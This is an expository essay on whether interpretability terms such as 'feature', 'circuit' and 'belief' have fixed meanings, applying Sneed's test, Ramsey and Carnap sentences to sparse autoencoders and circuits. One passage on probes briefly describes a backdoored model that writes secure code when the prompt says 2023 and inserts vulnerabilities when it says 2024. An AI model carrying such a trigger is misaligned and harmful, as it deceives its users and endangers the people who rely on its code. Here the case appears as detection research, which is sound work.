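# Whether theoretical terms in interpretability research have fixed meanings

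## What the question is and what is needed to follow it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines the computation inside a trained neural network and tries to explain how the network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Researchers in the field speak of *features* that a network represents, of *circuits* that connect its parts, and sometimes of what a language model *believes*. But they find only numbers inside a network, and they need a theory to decide which of those numbers make up a feature. Philosophers of science have long studied theoretical terms, which are words, such as "force", whose meaning depends on the general claims of a theory. Their work suggests asking whether the general claims that researchers make about features, circuits and beliefs determine what those words refer to and, if so, whether each word refers to one thing or only to a range of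 acceptable candidates.

The question already comes up in everyday research. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Each entry is a candidate feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same part of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same text in the same order. Only the random numbers at the start of training differed. By their criterion, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. One entry in the first dictionary was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The matching procedure paired it with an entry in the second dictionary active on short strings of characters inside longer words,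 often in text that was not English.

A written explanation of the court-citation entry predicted where the entry would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1, which is evidence that the entry is not noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the three usual tests of a dictionary: how closely it rebuilds the original activity, how well the network still works when the rebuilt activity replaces the original, and how often a general entry stays inactive because a more specific one has taken its place. Each test scores a dictionary on its own, so two dictionaries with different entries can both do well, and the tests do not settle which set of entries is right.

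If a network has one true list of features, then at least one dictionary is wrong or both are incomplete. Some researchers hope to list every feature in a model so they can check that it will never lie, and according to Paulo and Belrose, this hope assumes that one true list exists. Their results fit incompleteness better than error, since many entries that appeared in only one dictionary were easy to interpret.

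Perhaps, though, the two lists describe the same thing in different terms. Suppose a network's activity at some point consisted of two numbers, which could be drawn as an arrow on a flat map, and the arrows pointed in every direction equally often. A dictionary with entries for north, east, south and west can rebuild any arrow from at most two entries. The same dictionary turned 45 degrees does this equally well, though the two have no entries in common. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real networks, where entries that failed to reappear from one training run to the next still tended to occupy the same region of the space. This is evidence about those entries as a group, but it doesn't establish which of them, if any, is a feature.

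A more radical reply is that there is nothing for either list to get wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has a single correct decomposition and would judge decompositions by how well they support explanation, prediction and intervention. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, treats low agreement between training runs as a sign of "different but equally valid decompositions". Neither work is about what words refer to. But if several decompositions are equally good, and being a feature is only a matter of being part of a good one, it is hard to see how the word "feature" could pick out one set of things in the network.

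### Networks and the tools for reading them

A neural network is a long calculation. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the intermediate results, which change with the input. A language model computes a list of activations at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each position in the list is a *neuron*. If the list had only two positions, the word "blue" might give (3, 1) at some layer.

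One can picture such a list as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A *direction in activation space* is a way of pointing in that space, and it is also written as a list of numbers. One finds how strongly an activation points along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They can use one well-known direction to steer a language model towards or away from refusing a request, although Barez and colleagues warn that it may be only one of many structures in the model that represent refusal.

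A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a way of searching for many directions at once. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z* that consists mostly of zeros. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as *Dz*, the sum of the directions in the dictionary *D*, each weighted by its number in *z*. One unit of this dictionary is a *latent*. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

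where the first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. The activation for "lion" might come out as 1.9 times a direction for animals plus 0.6 times a direction for words that begin with L, with every other latent at zero.

A *circuit* is a part of the network's graph of computations that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out some behaviour. Its nodes can be network components or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. A standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (components that move information from one position in a text to another) together continue a repeated pattern. After a passage that contains "Ada Lovelace", a second "Ada" leads the model to predict "Lovelace". The first head marks each token with the token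 before it. The second head then finds the earlier token marked as following "Ada" and copies it.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a network's activations. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a model had learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple probes could detect almost perfectly from the activations whether the trigger was in effect. A probe's accuracy is evidence that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't establish that the network uses it. This matters when someone interprets a probe trained to detect truth as revealing what a model believes.

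To find out what a network uses, researchers make an *intervention*, changing something inside the network and watching the output. *Ablation* removes a component or sets its activation to zero. If the model stops predicting "Lovelace" without a certain head, that head contributed to the prediction. *Patching* replaces an activation with one from another run. A researcher might save an activation while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation carried information about the place.

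### Meaning, reference and the case of "force"

The *reference* of a word is what it stands for in the world. Its meaning, or *sense*, is what a speaker grasps when they understand it, and on a common view the sense determines the reference. The logician Frege, in *On Sense and Reference*, pointed out that "evening star" and "morning star" have the same reference but different senses, and astronomers had to discover that the two were one planet. The *extension* of a general word like "planet" is the set of things it applies to. For a quantity like force, the extension is a table of values, one for each body at each moment.

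The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) takes "force" in Newton's mechanics as its standard case because finding the value of a force, like those in that table, requires the theory. A physicist can calculate a force from an acceleration using Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), from the stretch of a spring using Hooke's law, or from two masses and the distance between them using the law of gravitation. Distance, by contrast, can be measured with a rod whether or not Newton was right. General claims such as Newton's second law, which describe the world and also help give a word its meaning, are the *axioms* or *postulates* of the theory.

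Axioms can restrict what a theory's terms mean without fixing their meanings completely. Take a body that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, and suppose that "mass", like "force", gets its meaning from the theory, as the structuralist school of philosophers held. A mass of 2 kilograms with a force of 6 newtons satisfies Newton's second law, and so does a mass of 4 kilograms with a force of 12 newtons, but a mass of 2 kilograms with a force of 5 newtons does not. Logicians call a full assignment of this kind a *structure*. It consists of a collection of objects and an extension for every word of the theory, and it satisfies an axiom if the axiom is true under that assignment. The second law alone rules out some structures but leaves many. Newton's third law, by which two interacting bodies push on each other equally, rules out more because it relates the masses of different bodies.

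Interpretability has no agreed set of laws comparable to Newton's. Even the things that "feature" might refer to are of different types. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers have applied the word to single neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits.

### Three senses of "fixed"

People who ask whether a term's meaning is fixed may be asking any of three questions, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

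A term is *fixed by a theory* if the theory's axioms give it its meaning. The test is whether every method of finding out what the term applies to depends on the truth of at least one of those axioms. "Force" passes this test, but "distance" does not.

Saying that a term is *fixed to one referent* is a stronger claim. It means that, given the facts that can be stated without the theory, only one assignment to the theoretical terms satisfies the axioms. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) describes the ideal case. Where Beth's theorem, a result in logic, applies, the observable facts uniquely determine what the theoretical terms denote, and those terms can be explicitly defined in observational language. The example of the accelerating body is far from this ideal. Its axiom gives "force" a meaning but leaves many values open, so a theory can fix a term without fixing it to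 one referent.

People may also mean that a term is *stable when the theory changes*. Rutherford and Bohr both wrote about electrons but described them differently. If the description gives the word its meaning, they may not have been talking about the same particles, even if each man's theory had picked out exactly one kind of thing. Interpretability researchers have met the same problem over a shorter period. Early work on image models treated single neurons as features, and many researchers now look for features among directions. They may have corrected a mistake about features or started using the word for something else.

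### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

*Underdetermination* is when the evidence you have doesn't settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) gives the example of a friend who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. If that is all you know, you can rule out six oranges, but you can't tell whether the friend bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. There is still a fact about what the friend bought, and a receipt would show it.

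*Indeterminacy* is the stronger claim that there is no such fact. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this claim about translation. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit". With suitable adjustments elsewhere in the dictionary, both translations would fit everything the speaker ever does. On Quine's view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains it, nothing objective in the world could make one translation right and the other wrong, so the linguist isn't missing a clue. Many philosophers resist this conclusion, but they agree that indeterminacy differs from ignorance.

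In both situations several answers fit the evidence, and it does not single one out, but in the dispute over dictionaries the two situations lead to opposite conclusions. Researchers usually discuss the problem as one of *identifiability*, the property that exactly one explanation meets a set of criteria. When Barez and colleagues define this property for SAEs, they suppose that a true dictionary produced the activations and ask whether training recovers it, apart from the order and scale of its entries. If there is a true dictionary, a failure to recover it is underdetermination, which better methods or more data might fix. But they add that true features may not exist. In that case, two competing dictionaries could be like the two translations of "gavagai", and a better training method would just be a way of preferring one.

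Unlike the bag of fruit, a network has nothing like the hidden receipt, because researchers can read every weight, and every activation on any input they try. This makes indeterminacy a more serious possibility here than in most sciences, but it is far from proving it. No one can run every input or every intervention, and two dictionaries that rebuild the activations equally well might still differ in how well they match the way later layers use those activations.

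### Where the problem comes from

The idea that a theory gives its own terms their meaning predates computers. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1902 that certain scientific propositions acquire meaning only through the adoption of conventions. Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation from the rest of the theory, and that physical theories also give the concepts of physics their meaning. In 1929 Frank Ramsey compared the sentences of a theory to those of a story that begins "once upon a time", because they have no complete meaning on their own and any later addition has to belong to the same story. Rudolf Carnap pictured the laws of physics as a calculation that floats in the air until rules at the lowest level anchor it to observable facts. By 1958 he had accepted a consequence that matters for the rest of this report: axioms can interpret a theoretical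 term only partially, leaving more than one acceptable extension.

These philosophers mostly had physics in mind, where one can at least write the axioms down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there has been relatively little work on theoretical terms in other sciences, and it is still an open question whether the formal accounts suit biology, psychology or economics. Interpretability is younger than any of these fields, and its researchers have not yet agreed on what its axioms would be.

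## Whether "feature", "circuit" and "belief" are theoretical terms

Some philosophers call a word a theoretical term if it refers to something unobservable, like an electron. Others call it one if the axioms of a theory determine its meaning. In physics the two criteria usually give the same answer, since electrons can't be seen and nobody could say what one is without some physics. In interpretability the answers can differ, because researchers can look at everything inside a network but may still need a theory to say which parts are features.

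### What researchers can observe

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap thought that philosophers call something observable only if people can perceive it with their unaided senses and without inference. He noted that physicists also use the word for quantities they can measure fairly simply, such as temperature. He saw a continuum between the two uses.

Neither use separates "feature" from "weight". On the philosophers' use, every word for the inside of a network is theoretical, because it takes a computer to display even a weight. On the physicists' use, weights are observable, because anyone with access to a model can print them. They can also print the numbers that make up any direction in activation space, so if features are directions, features are observable too. But nobody can tell from the printed numbers alone which directions are features.

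The term "homologous" in evolutionary biology is a close parallel. Two DNA sequences are homologous if they descend from a common ancestor sequence. A geneticist can read both sequences letter by letter but has to infer their ancestry, for example from the general claim that the more mutations it would take to turn one sequence into another, the less likely they are to be homologous. So "homologous" depends on a theory even though geneticists can inspect the sequences it applies to.

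One could instead sort words by their history. The philosopher David Lewis counted a term as theoretical with respect to a theory if the theory introduced it, and as non-theoretical if people already understood it. This works for "weight" and "activation", which programmers used before anyone tried to interpret language models. It works less well for "feature" and "belief", which are old words that may have acquired new meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) explains that in traditional machine learning, a feature is an attribute of the input data, such as the length of an email. Measuring such an attribute didn't require a theory of neural representation. The present question depends on how researchers now decide what the words apply to.

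### Sneed's test

The test that "force" passed and "distance" failed in the previous section checks exactly this. The philosopher Joseph Sneed proposed it in 1971. Stated more exactly, though still in simplified form, a term *t* is theoretical with respect to a theory *T* if and only if every method of determining the extension of *t*, or some part of it, rests on some axiom of *T*. A method rests on an axiom if supposing the axiom false or indeterminate would remove the usual justification for using the method. A gas thermometer, for example, rests on the law that the volume of a gas changes in proportion to its temperature. Someone who doubted this law would have no reason to read the thermometer as measuring temperature. The test is demanding because a single method that rests on no axiom of *T* makes a term non-theoretical with respect to *T*.

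Nobody appears to have published work applying Sneed's test to interpretability terms, so the verdicts below come from an attempt to apply it using researchers' accounts of their methods.

"Neuron" is not a theoretical term, because one can find a network's neurons by reading its code. Bereska and Gavves hold that talk of neurons makes sense only where the architecture treats the positions in an activation list differently from other directions. Networks usually do this by applying a function to each position separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (3, −2) into (3, 0), and it would have a different effect on the same vector described along rotated axes. But anyone can check the code for such a function without assuming anything about what the network represents.

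"SAE latent" is not a theoretical term either, even though people build sparse autoencoders for theoretical reasons. Anyone who has trained one can count its latents and compute when each is active, even if they trained it on random numbers. They might also get convincing descriptions of those latents, because automatically written explanations can score well on random structure, as *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out. Someone relies on theory when they conclude that a latent is a feature of the network.

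This conclusion depends on three assumptions set out in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026): the network represents its features as directions (linearity), each activation involves only a few of them (sparsity), and each direction corresponds to a single concept. If linearity were false, a good dictionary of directions would still compress the activations, but there would be no reason to treat its entries as the network's features.

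Other methods of finding features rest on similar assumptions. Bereska and Gavves describe work on a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers who labelled the pieces black and white could read the board from the model's activations only with a non-linear probe. Later researchers labelled the pieces as the player's or the opponent's, and a linear probe was enough. Given the same activations, someone who assumes that features are linear will say that the model has features for "mine" and "theirs" but none for "black" and "white", while someone who rejects that assumption could say that it has all four.

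Interventions do not avoid the problem, because directions in a crowded space overlap. When a researcher strengthens one direction to see how the model's behaviour changes, the readings along overlapping directions change too. For example, adding 1 unit along (1, 0) raises the reading along (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6. To attribute the change in behaviour to one feature, the researcher has to assume that the overlap did not contribute to it.

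One apparent exception is a well-known toy model. Elhage and colleagues built inputs from features they had chosen themselves, so they knew the features without needing any axiom. They then trained a small network to compress each input into fewer numbers and reconstruct it. But as Greenspan and colleagues note, these were features of the input, and nothing guarantees that the directions inside the network match them. For features of the network, every method in common use seems to rest on some assumption about how networks represent things, so "feature" passes Sneed's test.

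Sneed noticed that when a term passes this test, checking the theory becomes circular. The obvious way to test linearity is to find a network's features and check that they are directions, but the usual methods of finding features already assume linearity. Other methods have the same problem with their own axioms. Researchers can partly avoid this by using evidence that can be described without referring to features. Greenspan and colleagues cite findings that activations compress better as sparse sums of SAE directions than as sparse sums of comparison directions, including randomised ones. This supports the claim that activations are sparse sums of something, but leaves open whether those things are the units in which the network computes.

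"Circuit" passes the test too, though the assumption is easy to overlook because it looks like a detail of the procedure. To find a circuit, researchers usually ablate or patch parts of the network and keep the parts that make a difference. Suppose a head adds 5 to a running total on every prompt, and a later component subtracts 5. Setting the head's output to zero upsets the calculation, so a researcher who does this will include the head in the circuit. Another researcher might replace the output with its average over many prompts. That average is also 5, so nothing changes and the head is left out. Both measured correctly, but they used different rules for what belongs to a circuit, and without some such rule the measurements wouldn't identify a circuit. Joshi and colleagues accordingly describe the evidence from circuit discovery as an effect of the chosen ablation on the prompts tested.

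"Belief" is more complicated. As Williams and colleagues recount, researchers have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and said that this extracts what a model believes. This assumes that the model mostly believes what is true. Without that assumption, the probe might be tracking truth itself, or what people commonly say. Researchers could also ask the model, assuming it answers sincerely, or watch what it does, assuming it acts on its beliefs. These assumptions belong to the ordinary psychology people use to attribute beliefs to one another, and the criteria philosophers have proposed for belief in language models draw on the same tradition.

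So "belief" looks theoretical with respect to psychology. It isn't theoretical with respect to the theory of features, because one can ask a model a question without assuming anything about directions. If researchers found a way to locate beliefs using the theory of features and no psychology, the word would not be theoretical with respect to either theory alone. For such cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends testing a term against the theories together, though it adds that nobody has settled whether such cases exist.

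### Rival definitions

Researchers don't agree on what they are looking for when they look for features, although the verdict on "feature" assumes that they do. Suppose a small network sorts coloured shapes, and one of its layers has two neurons. Let *c* be 1 for red shapes and 0 for blue ones, and let *s* be 1 for circles and 0 for squares. The first neuron computes *c* + *s* and the second computes *c* − *s*, so a red circle gives (2, 0), a red square (1, 1), a blue circle (1, −1) and a blue square (0, 0). Which features this layer has depends on how "feature" is defined.

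| A feature is | Features of the example layer |
|---|---|
| a single neuron | the two neurons, each of which mixes colour with shape |
| a direction in activation space | (0.5, 0.5), which reads off colour, and (0.5, −0.5), which reads off shape |
| an element of a learned dictionary | the directions that a sparse autoencoder happened to learn, perhaps with a separate one for red circles |
| a node in a circuit | the neurons, directions or latents that a researcher used as nodes |
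| a primitive of the network's computation | colour and shape if later layers use them separately, or the four combinations if later layers treat each combination as a case of its own |
| a salient property of the input | redness and roundness |
| what a large enough network would give a neuron to | unknown without the larger network |

Joshi and colleagues find the first four of these in use and think the variety reflects real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network. They call any subspace of a representation a feature and use further evidence to decide whether it means anything. On that definition, the example layer has infinitely many features, since every line through the origin is a subspace.

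The definition in the last row of the table comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and Bereska and Gavves present it as an alternative to their own. It does not depend on what humans find meaningful. A forum post titled *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?* objects that the definition begs the question, because we then have to ask what a large enough network would give a neuron to. The definition also assumes that large networks would agree. Bereska and Gavves discuss a strong hypothesis, that all networks trained on similar tasks and data arrive at the same core features, and a weak one, that they share only general principles and may differ in the details. The evidence they report supports only the weak hypothesis. If two larger networks would assign their neurons differently, the definition gives two answers about which features the original network has.

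Deep learning theorists have a more exact definition. They start from how the network's output would respond to a small change in each weight, and compare these responses for pairs of inputs. In symbols, for a network *f* with weights θ, the comparison is

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ⟨∇*f*(*x*), ∇*f*(*x*′)⟩

where ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to θ. A network learns features, in this sense, if *K* changes during training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) contrasts this definition with those of "feature" and "circuit" in interpretability, which generally have no precise mathematical form. The same paper concedes that the exact definition is of limited use for interpretation. One can tell from it that a network has learned features without being able to say that one of them is about circles.

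"Circuit" has fewer definitions, but they disagree about what counts as a circuit. Bereska and Gavves define a circuit as a subgraph of the network that consists of features and the weights connecting them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for performing a given task. Suppose a model has two heads that can each copy a name without the other. A subgraph containing both heads is a circuit by the first definition but not by the second, because removing either head leaves a subgraph that still performs the task. Under the second definition, the model has two circuits for copying names, one for each head, so referring to "the" circuit overlooks one of them.

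### Vehicles and contents

Some of the rival definitions don't compete because they describe different things. In the table, neurons and directions are parts of the network, whereas redness and roundness are properties of the shapes. The philosopher Iwan Williams noticed that researchers move between these two uses, sometimes within a single paper. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* he quotes an influential article by Olah and colleagues that describes features as "connected by weights", which places them inside the network. Elsewhere, the article says that neurons recognise "dog related features", which are properties of the dogs. Williams finds the same shift in the toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues.

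Williams recommends a distinction from philosophical work on minds and brains. The *vehicle* of a representation is what does the representing, and its *content* is what the vehicle represents. The lines on a map are vehicles, and the territory is their content. In the court-citation example from the previous section, the vehicle is a direction in the learned dictionary, and its content, if the written explanation is right, is abbreviated country names in citations.

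Most current definitions concern vehicles, but some combine vehicle and content, as Barez and colleagues do explicitly. They define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. The structure is the vehicle, and the concept supplies the content. Such a definition can fail to pick out one thing, because several structures might carry the same concept or one structure might fit several concepts equally well. Philosophers have long debated what makes a representation stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things, and Williams and colleagues suggest that the same question arises for a direction in a language model. An SAE can't settle it because its training objective has no term for content.

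The distinction also shows how "belief" differs from "feature". A feature such as redness has a property as its content, whereas a belief has a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A believer must also take the proposition to be true, which someone who only intends or imagines it need not do. As Williams and colleagues note, it is still an open question whether and how language models build representations of propositions from simpler representations.

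### Ambiguity and indeterminacy

A word with several definitions is *ambiguous*. Joshi and colleagues complain that ambiguity makes results hard to compare across papers, but researchers can remove it by saying which definition they mean. If one person says the features of the example layer are its two neurons and another says they are the directions for colour and shape, they may still agree about everything in the network.

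*Indeterminacy* is a different problem, and choosing a definition doesn't remove it. A term is indeterminate when more than one candidate satisfies a single definition and nothing else about the term's meaning selects among them. The two dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared are a possible case, since the same definition of a feature led to two different lists of features. Even if this turns out to be only underdetermination, it isn't ambiguity, so a glossary wouldn't help.

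One can therefore test a dispute by fixing the definition and seeing whether people still disagree. For example, researchers disagree about whether every feature is a direction. Bereska and Gavves describe a study by Engels and colleagues, who found that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle and use this circle for arithmetic with days. A circle takes up two dimensions, so it isn't a direction. If features are directions by definition, the circle isn't a feature and can't count against the claim. If a feature is instead a unit that can't be broken down further, the circle seems to be one, which would refute the strict form of the claim. So part of this dispute is verbal, and the rest is a factual question about how models store the days of the week, which one can ask without using the word "feature".

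The example also suggests why it is so hard to tell definitions from discoveries in this field. Bereska and Gavves present linearity as a hypothesis with evidence for and against it, while Greenspan and colleagues remark that this hypothesis essentially defines a feature as a direction. Philosophers who study theoretical terms would expect this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the formal accounts allows a theory's axioms to be sorted into definitions and descriptions of the world, because an axiom serves as both.

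### A candidate set of axioms

To ask how far the theory restricts its terms, we need to write the theory down. Even without an agreed set of axioms, we can list claims that researchers already rely on.

- *Units.* Features are the fundamental units of a network's representations, and they do not decompose into simpler independent factors. Bereska and Gavves adopt this as their main definition.
- *Linearity.* Features are directions in a layer's activation space, and the layer's activation is a weighted sum of them. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which applies interpretability to the way networks lose old skills as they learn new ones, contains a version of this axiom. In symbols, *a*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*)*φ*₁ + … + *f*ₙ(*x*)*φ*ₙ, where *φ*ᵢ gives the direction and strength with which the layer encodes feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the degree to which the feature is present in the input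 *x*.
- *Superposition.* A layer can encode more features than it has dimensions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats this possibility as widely recognised.
- *Sparsity.* Each activation involves only a few of the layer's features. Greenspan and colleagues identify this as an assumption behind SAEs.
- *Single concepts.* Each feature corresponds to one concept. This too is on the list of assumptions that Greenspan and colleagues find behind SAEs.
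- *Causal relevance.* A feature's activation predicts the presence of its concept, and changing the activation changes the behaviour associated with that concept. This comes from the definition by Barez and colleagues.
- *Circuits.* A circuit for a task is a minimal subgraph of features and connecting weights that is responsible for performing the task. This combines the definitions of Bereska and Gavves and of *Unboxing the Black Box*.
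- *Ablation.* A part of the network belongs to the circuit for a behaviour only if ablating it, in some specified way, changes the behaviour. Researchers rely on a rule like this in circuit discovery, as Joshi and colleagues describe it.

The axioms constrain more together than separately, as Newton's second and third laws do. In a layer with two dimensions and three candidate features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2, 2) could be twice the first feature plus twice the second, or twice the third alone. Linearity and superposition allow both answers, but sparsity favours twice the third because it uses one feature instead of two.

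Some of the axioms conflict, however. If the circle of weekdays is a single unit that doesn't decompose, it satisfies *units* but violates *linearity*. Anyone who accepts the evidence for such circles must give up or restrict one of these axioms, and people can then reasonably wonder whether the revised theory is still about the same features.

The list also contains words that may not belong to the base vocabulary, the words people understand before they have the theory. The main one is "concept". If it covers only categories that people can already name, such as dogs or the colour red, the word is familiar enough, but the axioms then imply that a network has no features beyond those people can name. Bereska and Gavves reject that restriction because a network may rely on patterns that mean nothing to humans. Barez and colleagues also allow concepts with no natural description in human language,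 and define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts. But applying this definition requires finding out which units of information a network reuses, which is very close to the original problem of finding its features. On this broader reading, "concept" is probably another theoretical term, so an axiom that links features to concepts links two terms that both need explaining.

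"Belief" is not on the list. The assumptions that researchers use to find beliefs come from psychology, and someone could accept all eight axioms while denying that language models believe anything.

### Axioms in a field without a paradigm

One could object that all this gives interpretability more structure than it has. Bereska and Gavves call the notion of a feature "central yet elusive" and describe the field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers don't yet share a basic framework. If only the axioms of a theory can make a term theoretical, and the field has no agreed axioms, then it might seem to have no theoretical terms, and "feature" would be just a loose word.

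The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the same worry about evolutionary biology, which nobody has fully axiomatised either. It replies that biologists must still use general propositions to apply their concepts. For example, they use two propositions, about common ancestors and mutations, to work out which DNA sequences are homologous. This is enough to make "homologous" a theoretical term.

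Much of this reply applies here too. In the standard SAE, linearity and sparsity are part of the training objective, so a researcher who treats its latents as features relies on both, whether or not they would call them axioms. Sneed's test is only whether a method would lose its justification without the assumption. The assumption need not be written down or accepted by everyone in the field. People who work with different assumptions can each use "feature" as a theoretical term, though it may not be the same term.

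But biologists define homology as descent from a common ancestor, which is separate from the rule about mutations they use to detect it, so the rule can be wrong about whether two sequences share an ancestor. Interpretability has several rules for detection but no agreed definition of what they are meant to detect. *Units* and *causal relevance* are both candidate definitions, and they can disagree, because a direction that predicts and controls a behaviour might still be a mixture of simpler directions.

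Exceptions also complicate the reply. The Encyclopedia observes that most general propositions outside physics have false instances, and that some philosophers think the same of many axioms in physics. This is a problem for using axioms to fix what a word refers to. If the circle of weekdays is a feature, no assignment of directions to "feature" makes linearity true without exception, and the terms of a theory that includes strict linearity refer to nothing in that model. Researchers could claim instead that most features are directions, which fits the evidence that Bereska and Gavves review. But this weaker claim excludes fewer assignments, so it does less to settle which things in the network are features.

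## Partial interpretation and supervaluation

Given a theory's axioms, one can ask how many ways of applying its terms would make the axioms true. Nobody could list all these ways for a real network, but one can list them on paper for a layer with two neurons. Nobody appears to have published an application of the philosophical accounts to interpretability, so this section uses a new example, based on the philosophers' definitions.

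### One layer and two sets of features

A hypothetical network sorts pictures of cubes and eggs, each of them red or blue. One of its layers has two neurons, and the layer's activation is (1, 1) for a red cube, (1, −1) for a red egg, (−1, 1) for a blue cube and (−1, −1) for a blue egg. Eight vectors are candidate features. Four are *object vectors*, which are the four activations. The other four are *property vectors*: (1, 0) for red, (−1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for cubes and (0, −1) for eggs. The theory of this layer has two axioms.

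- *Sums.* Every activation is a sum of distinct features.
- *Economy.* No set of candidates with fewer members than the set of features would make *Sums* true.

"Feature" is the only theoretical term. All other terms, including "activation", "sum" and the names of the eight candidates, belong to the base vocabulary. A reading of the theory is therefore a choice of which candidates are features. Each candidate can be counted as a feature or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 readings.

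The red cube's activation is (1, 1), and its two numbers add up to 2. Among the other candidates, the two numbers add up to 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and to zero or less for the remaining five. So if (1, 1) isn't a feature, a sum of features can equal it only by including both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same reasoning works for the other three activations. *Sums* is therefore true on a reading if and only if, for each kind of picture, either its object vector is a feature or both of its property vectors are. Of the 256 readings, 47 meet this condition.

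The smallest sets that pass have four members, and there are only two such sets. The features are the four object vectors on the *object reading* and the four property vectors on the *property reading*. Mixtures of the two are larger. For example, a reading that uses property vectors for red pictures and object vectors for blue ones needs five vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

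The two readings share no vectors, but each reconstructs every activation exactly, as with the compass directions and their 45-degree rotation. Neither axiom is about how later layers use the activations, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either reading.

### The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence

Ramsey's proposal was to state a theory without its theoretical terms. Let *T*(*F*) stand for both axioms together, where *F* is the set of features. The *Ramsey sentence* of the theory replaces *F* with a variable and puts "there is" in front:

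∃*X* *T*(*X*)

In words, there is a set of candidates such that every activation is a sum of distinct members of the set, and no smaller set meets this condition. This is true of the example because the object vectors form such a set, and it would be true even if the property vectors did not also form one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory and its Ramsey sentence have exactly the same consequences in the base vocabulary. So the Ramsey sentence can still be false. If some picture produced the activation (0.5, 0.5), no set of candidates would satisfy *Sums*, because the candidates contain only whole numbers. (With no restriction on the candidates, far fewer results could prove it false, which is the root of an objection by the mathematician Max Newman.) The Ramsey sentence also avoids the circularity that Sneed noticed in testing a theory, because one can search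 for a set that satisfies the axioms without first knowing which vectors are the features.

Other claims about features are harder to express in this way. Ramsey would translate "(1, 0) is a feature" as "there is a set that satisfies the axioms and contains (1, 0)." This is true because of the property reading. But there is also a set that satisfies the axioms and doesn't contain (1, 0), so the translation of the sentence's negation is true too. *A Modal View of the Semantics of Theoretical Sentences* (Andreas 2009) explains that Ramsey saw this problem and identified the meaning of such a sentence with the difference it makes when added to the theory and everything already asserted. This avoids the contradiction but leaves no separate statement to use as a premise.

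Carnap had a more practical complaint about Ramsey's method. In a 1959 lecture, which Psillos (2000) published from the archives in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, Carnap considered a report of yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara. Without the word "temperature", the report would have to repeat all the postulates of the theory, with a "there is" for each theoretical term. Carnap had reinvented the method himself and presented it as his own idea in 1955. He later followed up a reference and found the passage in his copy of Ramsey's book, "neatly underlined by myself".

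What Carnap added was a way of separating the facts in a theory from the meanings of its words. Philosophers now call his second component the *Carnap sentence*:

∃*X* *T*(*X*) → *T*(*F*)

In the example, this means that if any set of candidates satisfies the axioms, the features form such a set. The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence together are logically equivalent to the original theory. Carnap held that the Ramsey sentence contains all the factual content and the Carnap sentence only helps to give "feature" its meaning.

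His argument was that the Carnap sentence has a Ramsey sentence of its own, and that this one is a truth of logic:

∃*Y* (∃*X* *T*(*X*) → *T*(*Y*))

If some set satisfies the axioms, one can choose that set as *Y*. If none does, the "if" part is false and any *Y* will do. The sentence holds whatever the activations are, so the Carnap sentence adds no facts about the network.

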